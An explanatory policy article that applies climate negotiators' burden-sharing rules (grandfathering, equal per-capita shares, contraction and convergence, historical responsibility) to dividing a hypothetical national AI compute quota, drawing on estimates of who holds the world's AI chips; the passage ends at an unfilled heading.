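# Allocating national AI compute quotas among unequal states

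## What would a national compute quota limit, and who holds the compute now?

A national compute quota would limit the AI computing power a state may hold or use to its share of an agreed world total. No such quota exists. The idea comes from a wider debate about limiting advanced AI by international agreement, in which some people fear that developers will soon build systems nobody can control. Governments that agreed on a world total would still have to divide it. Climate negotiators have worked for more than thirty years on the same kind of problem, which is how to divide a limited quantity among states when some already use a great deal of it and others almost none.

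### Compute and its units

"Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) sets the threshold for a large-scale system at 10²³ FLOP, which corresponds to a training cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A stock of chips is measured in H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. A million H100-equivalents is any collection of chips with the same peak speed as a million H100s. H100-equivalents relate to FLOP roughly as kilowatts relate to kilowatt-hours, because they measure how fast chips can work rather than the total work done.

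Training an AI system means passing huge amounts of text, images or practice problems through a neural network and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well. For the largest systems, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of linked chips. Answering a question with the finished system takes far less computation, but a service with hundreds of millions of users still needs an enormous number of chips. A state that trains nothing may therefore still want a large stock of chips to run systems that others trained. Most AI chips can be used for both training and running systems.

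Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, as the newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The conversion works fairly well for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It is less reliable for running models, where the bottleneck is often how fast data arrives from memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits, has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but moves data to and from memory faster, so it is much more useful to a chatbot company than 0.15 of an H100.

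A treaty that froze every state's H100-equivalents would not necessarily freeze what states could do with them. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *AI chips* that the world's capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. On average, each H100-equivalent could do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of that year as at the start.

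### Why compute is the thing to limit

AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people. But anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and inspectors cannot control what engineers know. Chips are physical objects that need buildings, electricity and cooling, and a big site is visible from space. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's staff worked this out without an on-site count, using satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and what is known of Huawei's chips.

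The supply is also concentrated. Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, and Epoch AI has used this to trace where they end up, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the AI buildout because manufacturing capacity takes years to add. A state that left an agreement and lost its suppliers could not quickly replace them.

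Some chips go uncounted because they are smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export limits. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Trade statistics also show signs of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The world total was above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the median smuggling estimate is around 4% of the world's compute and about a third of China's. An error of this size would be tolerable to a verifier checking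 only the world total, but would prevent one from certifying China's share. US policymakers have therefore taken an interest in location verification, which lets a regulator establish where a chip is.

### A training threshold and a national quota

A training threshold limits the computation used to train any single AI system. It is the same for every state, so states don't have to divide anything among themselves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40% of that. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach it in about three days and could train more than a hundred such systems a year while fully complying. A state with a million could also comply fully while training more than a thousand a year, each in seven hours, and running the finished systems at ten times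 the scale.

A threshold limits the size of the largest AI system but does little about the gap between states. A national quota limits a state's total compute, whatever the chips are used for. Unlike a threshold, it requires someone to set a world total and decide each state's share. If the total were 15 million H100-equivalents, even one percent would be 150,000, or nearly two data centres the size of Horinger.

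Negotiators would also have to choose what the quota counts. They could limit capacity, in H100-equivalents held, or activity, in FLOP per year. Capacity is easier to check because an inspector needs to see chips rather than logs. But a capacity limit also counts idle hardware against a state's quota, which an importer short of electricity might reasonably resent. An agreement could contain both a threshold and quotas.

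### Three meanings of "a state's compute"

Applying a national quota requires a rule for what counts toward each state's total. The rule could count the chips on a state's territory, the chips its firms own, or the computing its residents use. Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre near Abu Dhabi with 100,000 H100-equivalents and rents all of it to a French AI developer. Counting by territory would assign the data centre's compute to the United Arab Emirates, counting by ownership would assign it to the United States, and counting by use would assign it to France.

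Real cases are harder to classify. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China that has spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers and rents them to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. That computing would count as Chinese under a quota based on use. It would count as Singaporean under one based on ownership, unless ownership is traced past the registration to whoever is behind the company. Under a quota based on territory, it would count toward whichever country houses the servers.

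Across the AI industry, companies often operate outside the country where they are headquartered. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the positions that countries occupy in making and operating AI, from raw materials to finished models. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of these positions, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link proves that a government controls the activity. In the Abu Dhabi case, the Emirati government could cut the power, and Washington could order the American owner to deny its customer access, but neither could simply take over the French developer's work.

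How a quota counts compute partly determines who can enforce it, and each method can be evaded in a different way. A firm whose home state has used up its share can build abroad if the quota counts by territory, or set up a foreign subsidiary if it counts by ownership. Counting by use comes closest to what most people care about, which is who gets the capability, but it is the hardest to enforce because cloud companies would have to establish and report who their customers are. ChinaTalk argues that the US government already needs this kind of know-your-customer scheme just to see what Chinese firms do with rented American chips.

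By any of these measures, private companies own most of the compute counted as a state's. As of May 2025, the largest known public AI supercomputer, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had less than a quarter of the performance of the largest known industry cluster, xAI's Colossus, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. The computing power of private clusters was growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of public clusters by a factor of 1.8. A government that accepted a national quota would mostly be limiting its companies, and would then have to divide the quota among them.

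### The present distribution

Nearly all the public figures on who holds compute go back to Epoch AI, whose staff have estimated it in several ways.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of known large clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% | Clusters that nobody has reported, and who uses the ones on the list |
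| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute acquired since 2022, by destination, from customs records and domestic production | 72% | about 10% | Shipments that customs records miss or misstate |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips by owner | 71% for five American firms alone | see below | Smaller owners, other chip designers, and who uses the chips |
| Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, July 2026 | More than 60 very large data centres, open or under construction | the largest number of sites | three sites | Almost three-quarters of deployed compute |

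The American share is similar on all of them. The five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71%, which is a minimum for American ownership because it excludes every other American company. The lead is not shrinking either, as the United States accounts for 78% of the compute acquired worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to 何.

China's share is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese firms just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The customs data give about 10%, including chips made in China, and the older cluster data give 15%. Some of the fall from 15% to 10% may be real, since American companies have been buying so fast, but the datasets also use different methods. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds, because coverage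 is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. With a world total of 15 million H100-equivalents, the negotiators' choice of dataset could change the estimate of China's compute by 1.5 million, more than eighteen times the compute at Horinger.

There are no comparable figures for how much compute each state uses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of the 2025 shares, notes that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, since customers anywhere can use many clusters through the cloud. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) adds that most of the leading AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their systems on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate how much compute those developers use, but it covers companies rather than states, and most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users.

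Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. Grunewald adds the chips abroad that Chinese customers use remotely, and estimates that smuggled and remote chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If the legally held half is the roughly 5% in the ownership data, then a rough guess is that Chinese users have about 10% of the world's compute. The customs figure is similar, but probably by coincidence, because the two figures include different chips.

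A country's measured share also depends on the unit. China has about 18% of the world's stock by number of chips, 何 reports, but 10% by performance, because it relies more on weaker chips. Its share would look larger still if measured by electricity. Horinger draws 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer than 500 per megawatt, while The Decoder's world figures (15 million H100-equivalents on a little over 10 gigawatts) come to about 1,500 per megawatt. A quota in megawatts would appeal to inspectors, who can estimate power from the outside, but Huawei would need about three times as much quota as the average owner for the same computing.

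In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Horinger with the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and found that Horinger had 7% of its capacity. The gap between the two countries is smaller, since the customs data show China with about a seventh of the compute the United States has. Comparing single sites is more useful for judging who could carry out the biggest training run, which is what a threshold would limit, than for judging national totals. China will not soon close either gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and it projects that Horinger will grow only to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

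Every other state shares what remains, about 18% on the customs data. Wealthy American allies have little of it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) calculate in *The Compute Coalition* that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon–Anthropic site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major site in operation. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that capacity at known or announced European sites of at least 10 megawatts will grow from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. This generously assumes that companies and governments build most of what they have announced.

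Public data give only an upper limit on Africa and Latin America's share of compute. Both regions fall within the same 18% as Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf states and South-East Asia, so their share must be small. Liu and Turobov profile 47 countries and territories, of which three are in Africa (Algeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa) and four are in Latin America (Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Peru). However, a country can be part of that supply chain by mining metals, without hosting any AI chips. Brazil is the only Latin American country where Europe 2031 lists large planned sites.

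All of these shares describe a stock that is changing very quickly. If the world's compute grew 2.6 times in a year, about three-fifths of it is less than a year old. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, shipments of Google's in-house chips came to 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what the smuggling estimate implies for China's entire stock at the end of 2025. The world total is also uncertain. Liang puts the 60-odd largest sites at 12 million H100-equivalents and 27% of deployed compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, January's 15 million would have reached only about 24 million by July. Most likely, the 12 million includes sites still under construction, but a treaty that gave each state a percentage of world compute would need a more certain total.

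## How did climate negotiators try to divide a limited total?

Climate negotiators were dividing the right to emit carbon dioxide. Warming is almost proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have emitted since industrialisation, so any limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions. Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions* that from 2013 onward the world could emit 1,400 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and industry and have an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Governments had no such figure when they began negotiating in the early 1990s, and mostly argued about yearly emissions and percentage cuts. But they already had to divide a total. Rich countries had produced most of the emissions so far, and whatever they went on emitting would leave less for everyone else.

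### Common but differentiated responsibilities

In September 1991 Brazil's delegation submitted a draft preamble for a climate treaty, under which states would contribute "in proportion to their historical responsibilities and their capabilities" (United Nations, *Set of informal papers provided by delegations*, 1991). Applying this rule would have required calculating a number for each state's responsibility and another for its capability.

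Under Article 3.1 of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, states should protect the climate on the basis of equity and according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. Negotiators call this principle CBDR. It distinguishes between states by their contribution to the problem and their means, but provides no way to measure either or weigh one against the other. The principle could therefore support both a poor country with high emissions that wanted to do less and neighbours that wanted it to do more.

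The convention's Annex I lists the industrialised countries, and in 1995 governments meeting in Berlin agreed to negotiate numerical limits for those countries only. Developing countries would continue to advance their existing commitments. Under this "Berlin Mandate", CBDR depended in practice on whether a country was on the list. Singapore and Kuwait were not, so they would get no limit, however rich they became. The list did not determine how the Annex I countries should divide the work among themselves, or how to divide a total that covered the whole world.

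### Grandfathering and equal per-capita shares

The least disruptive way to divide a total is grandfathering, which leaves every state's share unchanged. If a state emits *f* and the world emits *F*, the state gets *f/F* of whatever total the parties agree on. Equal percentage cuts have the same result, because they also leave shares unchanged. Before the Kyoto conference of 1997, some countries proposed such a cut for all of Annex I, called a "flat rate", and argued that anything else would be very difficult. *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways* (van den Berg et al., 2019) sorts allocation rules by their underlying principle and puts grandfathering under sovereignty. The justification is that long use of a resource creates a right to keep using it.

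In a paper printed in the UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate* (1997), Brazil's negotiators objected that a flat percentage cut penalises countries that kept their emissions low before the baseline year. Those countries have often made the cheap cuts already, and each further cut costs more than the last. According to the paper's data, the average American emitted 4.9 tonnes of carbon in 1990 and the average French person 1.7. A flat 20% cut would still have left the American with nearly three times the French allowance, and France would have had fewer easy savings left.

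Equal per-capita allocation divides the total by population instead of past use, so a state with *p* of the world's *P* people gets *p/P* of the total. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE) in Delhi made the best-known early case for this in *Global warming in an unequal world* (1991). They called it environmental colonialism to blame developing countries for climate change. They were responding to the World Resources Institute (WRI) in Washington, whose figures had put China and India among the largest contributors.

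The dispute was over an accounting convention. Oceans, soils and forests absorb part of what people emit, and the rest builds up in the air. WRI counted the same fraction of every country's emissions as staying in the air, which in effect divided the Earth's absorbing capacity in proportion to emissions. CSE's *Global Warming in an Unequal World* divided that capacity in proportion to population and gave each country a permissible level of emissions.

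Suppose natural sinks absorb 60 units a year. A rich country with 100 million people emits 80 units and a poor country with 300 million emits 40, so 60 units stay in the air. Under WRI's convention, the rich country is responsible for two-thirds of those 60 units. If the sinks belong equally to everyone, the rich country may emit 15 units and the poor one 45. The rich country is then 65 units over its allowance and responsible for all of the excess, while the poor one is 5 under and could sell its unused allowance. Agarwal and Narain wanted a worldwide system of tradable permits for such sales.

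Results from real data also varied widely. According to the India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, the American share of the world's net emissions was 17% on WRI's figures and 27.4% on CSE's, while China's was 6.4% and 0.57%, respectively.

### Contraction and convergence

Equal per-capita shares would have forced enormous cuts on rich countries at once. Aubrey Meyer, who ran a London campaign group called the Global Commons Institute, proposed phasing them in. Under contraction and convergence, the world total shrinks every year, and national shares move in a straight line from current emissions to equal per-capita levels by an agreed date, such as 2030 or 2040. States could trade their entitlements, and the parties would revise the rates as the science improved. If the transition lasts *T* years, a state's share after *t* years is

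share = (1 − *t/T*) × *f/F* + (*t/T*) × *p/P*

Suppose a rich state has 20% of the world's emissions and 5% of its people, while a poor state has 5% of the emissions and 20% of the people. If the world total falls steadily from 100 units a year to 25 over forty years, the rich state's allowance starts at 20 units, drops to about 8 after twenty years, and ends at 1.25. The poor state's allowance starts at 5, rises to about 8, and then falls back to 5. The poor state can increase its emissions only for a while, because the shrinking total eventually outweighs its growing share.

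The convergence date therefore greatly affects how much the rich state receives. Over the forty years, it receives 14% of world emissions. If convergence took only twenty years, it would receive about 10%. Most of the emissions come early, when shares are still close to where they started, so a long transition involves more grandfathering than the final shares suggest.

Contraction and convergence won more official sympathy than most of its rivals. India promoted it, and advisory bodies in Germany and Britain discussed it favourably, according to the Australian Garnaut Climate Change Review's *C&C in Garnaut Report*. Meyer and Weir (2006), in *Support Grows For Equity-Based Global Warming Plan*, write that it had been the official position of the Africa Group, the African states' negotiating bloc, for ten years. However, Meyer was not a neutral source, and a bloc can hold an official position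 without making it a condition for signing.

### Historical responsibility

None of these rules counts what a country emitted before the negotiations started. Brazil's 1997 paper proposed to count those emissions by basing each country's responsibility on the warming it had caused. It argued that annual emissions are the wrong measure because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that a country's past emissions keep heating the planet.

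Brazil estimated countries' contributions to warming with a model simple enough for negotiators to check. Each year's emissions add to the concentration of a gas in the air, and this addition then decays exponentially. Carbon dioxide has a lifetime of 140 years in the model, so about 80% of what was emitted in 1990 would remain in 2020, compared with 8% of the methane. Warming is proportional to the running sum of concentrations, so an old tonne of carbon dioxide counts for every year it has spent in the air. The Annex I countries produced 75% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, but by this measure they had caused 88% of the warming up to then. Under the projection Brazil used, developing countries' annual emissions would match those of Annex I countries in 2037, but their contribution to warming would not do so until 2162.

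The rule itself divides cuts rather than allowances, and only among Annex I countries. The parties first choose a cut for the whole group, and each country then takes a part of it equal to its share of the group's warming. As a percentage of its own emissions, a country's cut works out as

cut = group cut × (share of the group's warming ÷ share of the group's emissions)

Brazil proposed a group cut of 30% by 2020, but illustrated the method with a cut of 20% by 2010.

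| Country | Share of Annex I emissions | Share of Annex I warming, counting emissions before 1990 | Cut by 2010 for a 20% group cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.3% | 14.1% | 66% |
| Germany | 7.3% | 10.2% | 28% |
| United States | 36.9% | 42.3% | 23% |
| Russia | 18.0% | 9.9% | 11% |
| Japan | 8.1% | 3.6% | 9% |

Britain and Japan were both rich in 1990, yet Britain would have had to cut its emissions more than seven times as deeply as Japan. If the group as a whole had to cut by only a little over 30%, Britain would have had to cut by more than 100% under the same arithmetic.

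The British figure is less reliable than it looks. Brazil had emissions data for each country only from 1950, so its experts estimated the years back to 1840 by fitting an exponential curve to each country's emissions between 1950 and 1973 and extending it backward. British emissions grew slowly in that period, so the curve falls slowly going back and assigns Britain very large emissions in the nineteenth century. Japan's grew fast, so its curve soon drops to almost nothing. Britain did industrialise first, but the 66% comes from a curve, not from records of coal burned. The model also leaves out the extra heat that a warmer Earth radiates to space, so it overstates the effect of early emissions.

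Negotiators declined to adopt Brazil's proposal at Kyoto and sent it for technical study instead. When they discussed it in Bonn in June 1998, China endorsed it, while the EU, the United States, Switzerland and Australia questioned the reconstruction of past emissions and the availability of data, as the India Environment Portal's *A Brazilian Proposal* reports. Greenpeace also thought the method needed work. The main complaint is in the headline of edie's *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries contribution to CO2 increases*. Better data could have fixed much of this. But the countries that doubted the data would also have borne the burden under the rule, and it is hard to say how much of their objection was technical.

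Brazil's paper also proposed that an Annex I country that exceeded its ceiling could either buy unused allowance from another or pay into a "clean development fund" at a rate equivalent to $10 per tonne of carbon. Each developing country could draw on the fund up to a limit proportional to its own contribution to warming. The largest emitters among them would have been entitled to the most, on the reasoning that money should go where it would avoid the most emissions.

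### Capability and Greenhouse Development Rights

A country's past emissions are an unreliable guide to what it can afford. Russia, for example, had emitted a great deal but was poor in the 1990s. The simplest capability rule assigns larger cuts to countries with higher income per person. *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* (Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha, 2007) set out a framework called Greenhouse Development Rights, which combined capability with responsibility and measured both person by person. Christian Aid and the Heinrich Böll Foundation supported the framework, which has had a larger following among campaign groups than among governments.

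The framework starts with a development threshold of $9,000 a year per person, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. That was slightly above the world's average income as the report estimated it. People below the threshold owe nothing, wherever they live. A country's capacity (*C*) is all the income its residents have above the threshold. Its responsibility (*R*) is its carbon dioxide emissions since 1990, leaving out those from consumption below the threshold. The two go into one index:

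index = *R*^*a* × *C*^*b*, where *a* + *b* = 1

Baer and colleagues set *a* at 0.4 and *b* at 0.6 because they thought it less fair to charge a poor, high-emitting country than a rich, low-emitting one. They describe these values as one of many possible choices.

Counting capacity person by person takes account of inequality within countries. Baer and colleagues imagine two countries that a rule using national averages would treat alike, each with a million people and an average income of $5,000. In Fairland everyone earns $5,000, which is below the $9,000 threshold, so the country has no capacity. In Unfairland 98% of people earn $3,000 and 2% earn $103,000. Those 20,000 high earners each have $94,000 above the threshold, which gives Unfairland a capacity of $1.88 billion.

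| | Share of world population | Share of world income | Share of capacity | Share of responsibility | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.7% | 20.2% | 31.8% | 37.0% | 34.3% |
| European Union | 7.7% | 21.5% | 29.0% | 23.1% | 26.6% |
| China | 20.4% | 14.7% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 7.0% |
| India | 17.0% | 6.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If stopping climate change and adapting to it cost 1% of the world's income, the average bill for each person above the threshold would be $780 a year in the United States, $142 in China and $51 in India. These figures are for 2005, when about 80% of Chinese people lived below the threshold. China's share would rise as its people grew richer, without the need to renegotiate a list.

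The framework divides costs among states, so converting its shares into emissions allowances takes another step. Van den Berg and colleagues start with what each state would emit if nobody acted, and subtract its share of the cut the world needs. Suppose the world would emit 100 units but can emit no more than 40 under the target, so it has to cut 60. A state with 34% of the index must cut about 20 units. If it would have emitted only 15, its allowance is about minus 5. It has to stop emitting and also either pay for cuts in other countries or remove carbon dioxide from the air. Baer and colleagues intended this because they thought rich countries' obligations were too large to meet at home.

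### A blended formula

By 2014 two decades of negotiation had produced no agreed rule, and Raupach and colleagues tried to show what lay between the extremes. In their formula a state's share of the remaining carbon quota is

*s* = (1 − *w*) × *f/F* + *w* × *p/P*

The first fraction is the state's share of current emissions and the second is its share of population. The weight *w* runs from 0, which is pure grandfathering, to 1, which gives equal per-capita shares. At 0.5, a state gets the average of the two. The states' allocations add up to 100% whatever *w* is, because each fraction sums to 100% across all states. Raupach and colleagues describe the formula as a simplified form of contraction and convergence, with a weight in place of a timetable. The earlier example of a forty-year transition corresponds to a *w* of 0.4.

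A state gains from a higher *w* if its emissions per person are below the world average and loses if they are above it. The size of the gain or loss varies between states. At *w* = 0.5, a poor state with 1% of the world's emissions and 10% of its people gets 5.5% of the quota, more than five times its share under grandfathering. A rich state with 20% of emissions and 5% of people gets 12.5%, a little over a third less than under grandfathering.

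Raupach and colleagues find the same lopsidedness in how fast each region would have to cut its emissions to stay within its quota for 2°C. The world would have to cut by 5.5% a year. With equal per-capita shares, Africa would have to cut by 1.4% a year and North America by more than 15%. Moving from grandfathering to *w* = 0.5 makes North America's rate about 30% higher and Africa's about 70% lower. China has to cut by about 8% a year under any weight, because its emissions per person were near the world average and still growing fast. On this evidence, China, the largest emitter, had the least reason to care which formula was chosen, at least among those that ignore historical emissions.

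Raupach and colleagues consider a blend the most viable option for practical reasons. Grandfathering would leave the poorest countries almost no room to develop, and no large economy could manage cuts of 15% a year. The power stations, vehicles and factories already running in North America, Europe and China would, over their normal lifetimes, emit more than those regions' equal per-capita quotas. Owners would have to scrap some early, or governments would have to buy quota from elsewhere. Trading could let one country use quota that another holds, but Raupach and colleagues leave open whether governments would ever pay that much.

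They also tested some of the choices negotiators fight over. One is whether to count emissions where goods are made or where they are consumed, which resembles the choice between counting compute by territory or by use. Counting by consumption lowers China's recent emissions by up to 20% but hardly changes how fast it must cut them. Replacing emissions with national income in the formula has a moderate effect, since rich countries have large shares of both. Counting past emissions has a very large effect, because developed regions have already used most of their shares or exceeded them.

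### What the comparisons found

Researchers have often compared these rules by applying them to the same targets. *Sharing the reduction effort to limit global warming to 2°C* (2010), which examined 19 studies, starts from an earlier finding that in 2020 developed countries as a group should emit 25–40% less than in 1990, and developing countries 15–30% less than they otherwise would. The first range is measured from past emissions and the second from projected emissions. If a developing country's emissions were on course to grow by half, a 15% cut from that path would still leave them more than a quarter higher than before.

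*Regional GHG reduction targets based on effort sharing* (Höhne, den Elzen and Escalante, 2014) compared more than 40 studies and found that a region's target differs greatly from rule to rule. Rules that stress responsibility, capability and need gave the rich countries of the OECD relatively strict targets, as did rules that equalise emissions per person over a long period including the past. Höhne and colleagues also warned that the studies cover only a small proportion of the possible rules. A range drawn from published studies therefore reflects which rules researchers happened to pick, so falling inside it is weak evidence that a country's pledge is fair.

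Van den Berg and colleagues applied six allocation rules to the same data. In their version of equal cumulative emissions per person, a state's remaining budget is its population share of all past and future emissions, minus what it has already emitted. This gives developed countries negative budgets, some of them large, and Greenhouse Development Rights makes those budgets even more negative. The researchers also calculated which division of cuts would be cheapest for the world as a whole, ignoring fairness. Every rule except grandfathering gives developed countries a smaller budget than this least-cost division. Economists' models of the cheapest way to meet a target therefore favor rich countries, unless someone separately decides who pays for the cuts.

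The results depend on settings as well as rules. Britain's allocation, for example, will be very different if a study counts emissions from 1850 rather than 1990. Van den Berg and colleagues chose their default settings by sending a questionnaire to their own co-authors, who came from many countries, and using the most popular answers. This is more open than most methods, but it still reflects only the views of one paper's co-authors.

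One of those defaults shows how grandfathering can enter a result that looks neutral. The study's version of contraction and convergence gives current emissions and population equal weight, which is the same as setting Raupach's *w* at 0.5. Suppose an analyst tries to stay neutral by averaging three rules, namely grandfathering, equal per-capita shares, and contraction and convergence. Grandfathering makes up all of the first rule, none of the second and half of the third, so it makes up half of the average. A state with 20% of emissions and 5% of population then gets 12.5%, two and a half times its population share. Adding more rules changes grandfathering's share of the average but does not remove it. WRI's 1990 figures had a similar flaw, because WRI allocated the sinks in proportion to emissions without presenting this as a choice.

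This is a reasonable objection to any study that presents an average as a measure of what is fair. Each rule in the average affects the result, and the analyst chooses which rules to include. The objection has less force against Raupach and colleagues, who state their weight openly and defend a blend as something countries might accept. The problem arises when other people quote the result as a country's "fair share" and leave out the practical reasons for the compromise.

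### From formulas to self-set contributions

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the one climate agreement that fixed national quantities, and its negotiators used none of these formulas. They settled on an average cut of about 5% from 1990 levels for the Annex I countries and bargained over the rest. Miguez complains in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, a presentation from Brazil's science ministry, that they did not try to find an objective criterion.

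Brazil tried again before the Warsaw conference of 2013, when its foreign ministry announced a proposal for a common method for countries to calculate their historical responsibility (Bocchini, 2013, *Brazil wants each country's contribution to global warming calculated*). The campaigners' newsletter ECO called the proposal controversial but welcomed it as a way to start formal work on measuring equity. At the conference, governments invited one another to prepare national contributions of their own choosing, and this approach prevailed.

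Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. Each new contribution should go further than the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". The agreement has no formula for what a state should offer, and nothing ensures that the contributions together will keep warming within the agreed limit. The parties review their collective progress every five years. Outside the treaty, researchers still use allocation formulas to judge whether a pledge is large enough.

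CBDR survived too, but its meaning changed. The negotiators in Paris added the words "in the light of different national circumstances" and did not tie states' duties to the 1992 lists. Developed countries should still take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, and developing countries should move toward such targets over time. Every state now has to submit a contribution, including China and India, which had no numerical limits under Kyoto. In return, no state has to accept a number chosen by others. Giving up the attempt to divide a total made it possible for nearly every state to join.

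In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. It described common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) as reflecting a need to share burdens equitably, taking account of past and current emissions and of present means and circumstances. It placed states along a spectrum instead of in two groups. The most developed states, with large past emissions and ample resources, are at one end, and the least developed are at the other. States that have grown much richer since 1992 are in between, and some of them now emit a great deal and can afford to act. The opinion cites a finding that 42% of all greenhouse gas emissions since industrialisation took place between 1990 and 2019, which helps explain why a list from 1992 no longer fits.

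The Court said that CBDR guides the interpretation of treaties and customary law but creates no new obligations. It also declined to treat "polluter pays" as part of the applicable law, because the climate treaties do not contain it. Brazil had invoked "polluter pays" in 1997 to justify charging countries that exceeded their emissions ceilings.

The opinion still limits what states may pledge. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence in taking measures that fit their differentiated responsibilities and capabilities and can make an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. The Court gave no formula for deciding what is adequate. A rich state with a long history of emissions must do more than a poor one with almost none, but a lawyer trying to prove that the rich state's pledge was 10% too small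 would have to rely on the rules that governments had declined to adopt.

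## What share of compute would each climate rule give each state?

Suppose governments agreed on a world total of 100 units of compute. The tables below show how the rules that climate negotiators used or proposed would divide it, but they are not a forecast of what anyone would accept. The current shares, from Epoch AI's customs data, are 72% for the United States, about 10% for China and about 18% for everyone else. The population and GDP shares are rounded figures for the mid-2020s, with GDP at market exchange rates. The blend is Raupach's formula with *w* at 0.5, which averages a state's current share and its population share.

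| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| Blend, *w* = 0.5 | 38 | 13.5 | 48.5 |
| Shares by GDP | 26 | 17 | 57 |
| Equal per-capita shares | 4 | 17 | 79 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so one unit, or 1% of the total, is 171,000.

The United States loses under every rule except grandfathering. Each increase of 0.1 in *w* reduces its allocation by 6.8 units, and by the time *w* reaches a third it has less than half the world total. The loss is steep because the American share of world compute is far larger than the American share of world population. There is about one H100-equivalent for every 28 people in the United States, one for every 480 people worldwide and one for every 830 in China. The disparity is much smaller for carbon dioxide, where the American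 share of world emissions is about three times the American share of population.

China's position depends on the dataset. If it has 15% of the world's compute, as the May 2025 cluster data suggested, it gets 15 units under grandfathering and 17 under equal per-capita shares, so it has little reason to prefer either rule. Raupach and colleagues found much the same for its emissions. On the newer figure of 10%, China would get 10 units under grandfathering and 17 under equal per-capita shares. That is 70% more, but the 7 extra units are few compared with the 61 that would go to everyone else.

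China also gets 17 units under the GDP rule, because its income per person is close to the world average. But if negotiators adjusted GDP for price differences between countries, China would get about 20 units and the United States about 15.

### India, the European Union and Africa

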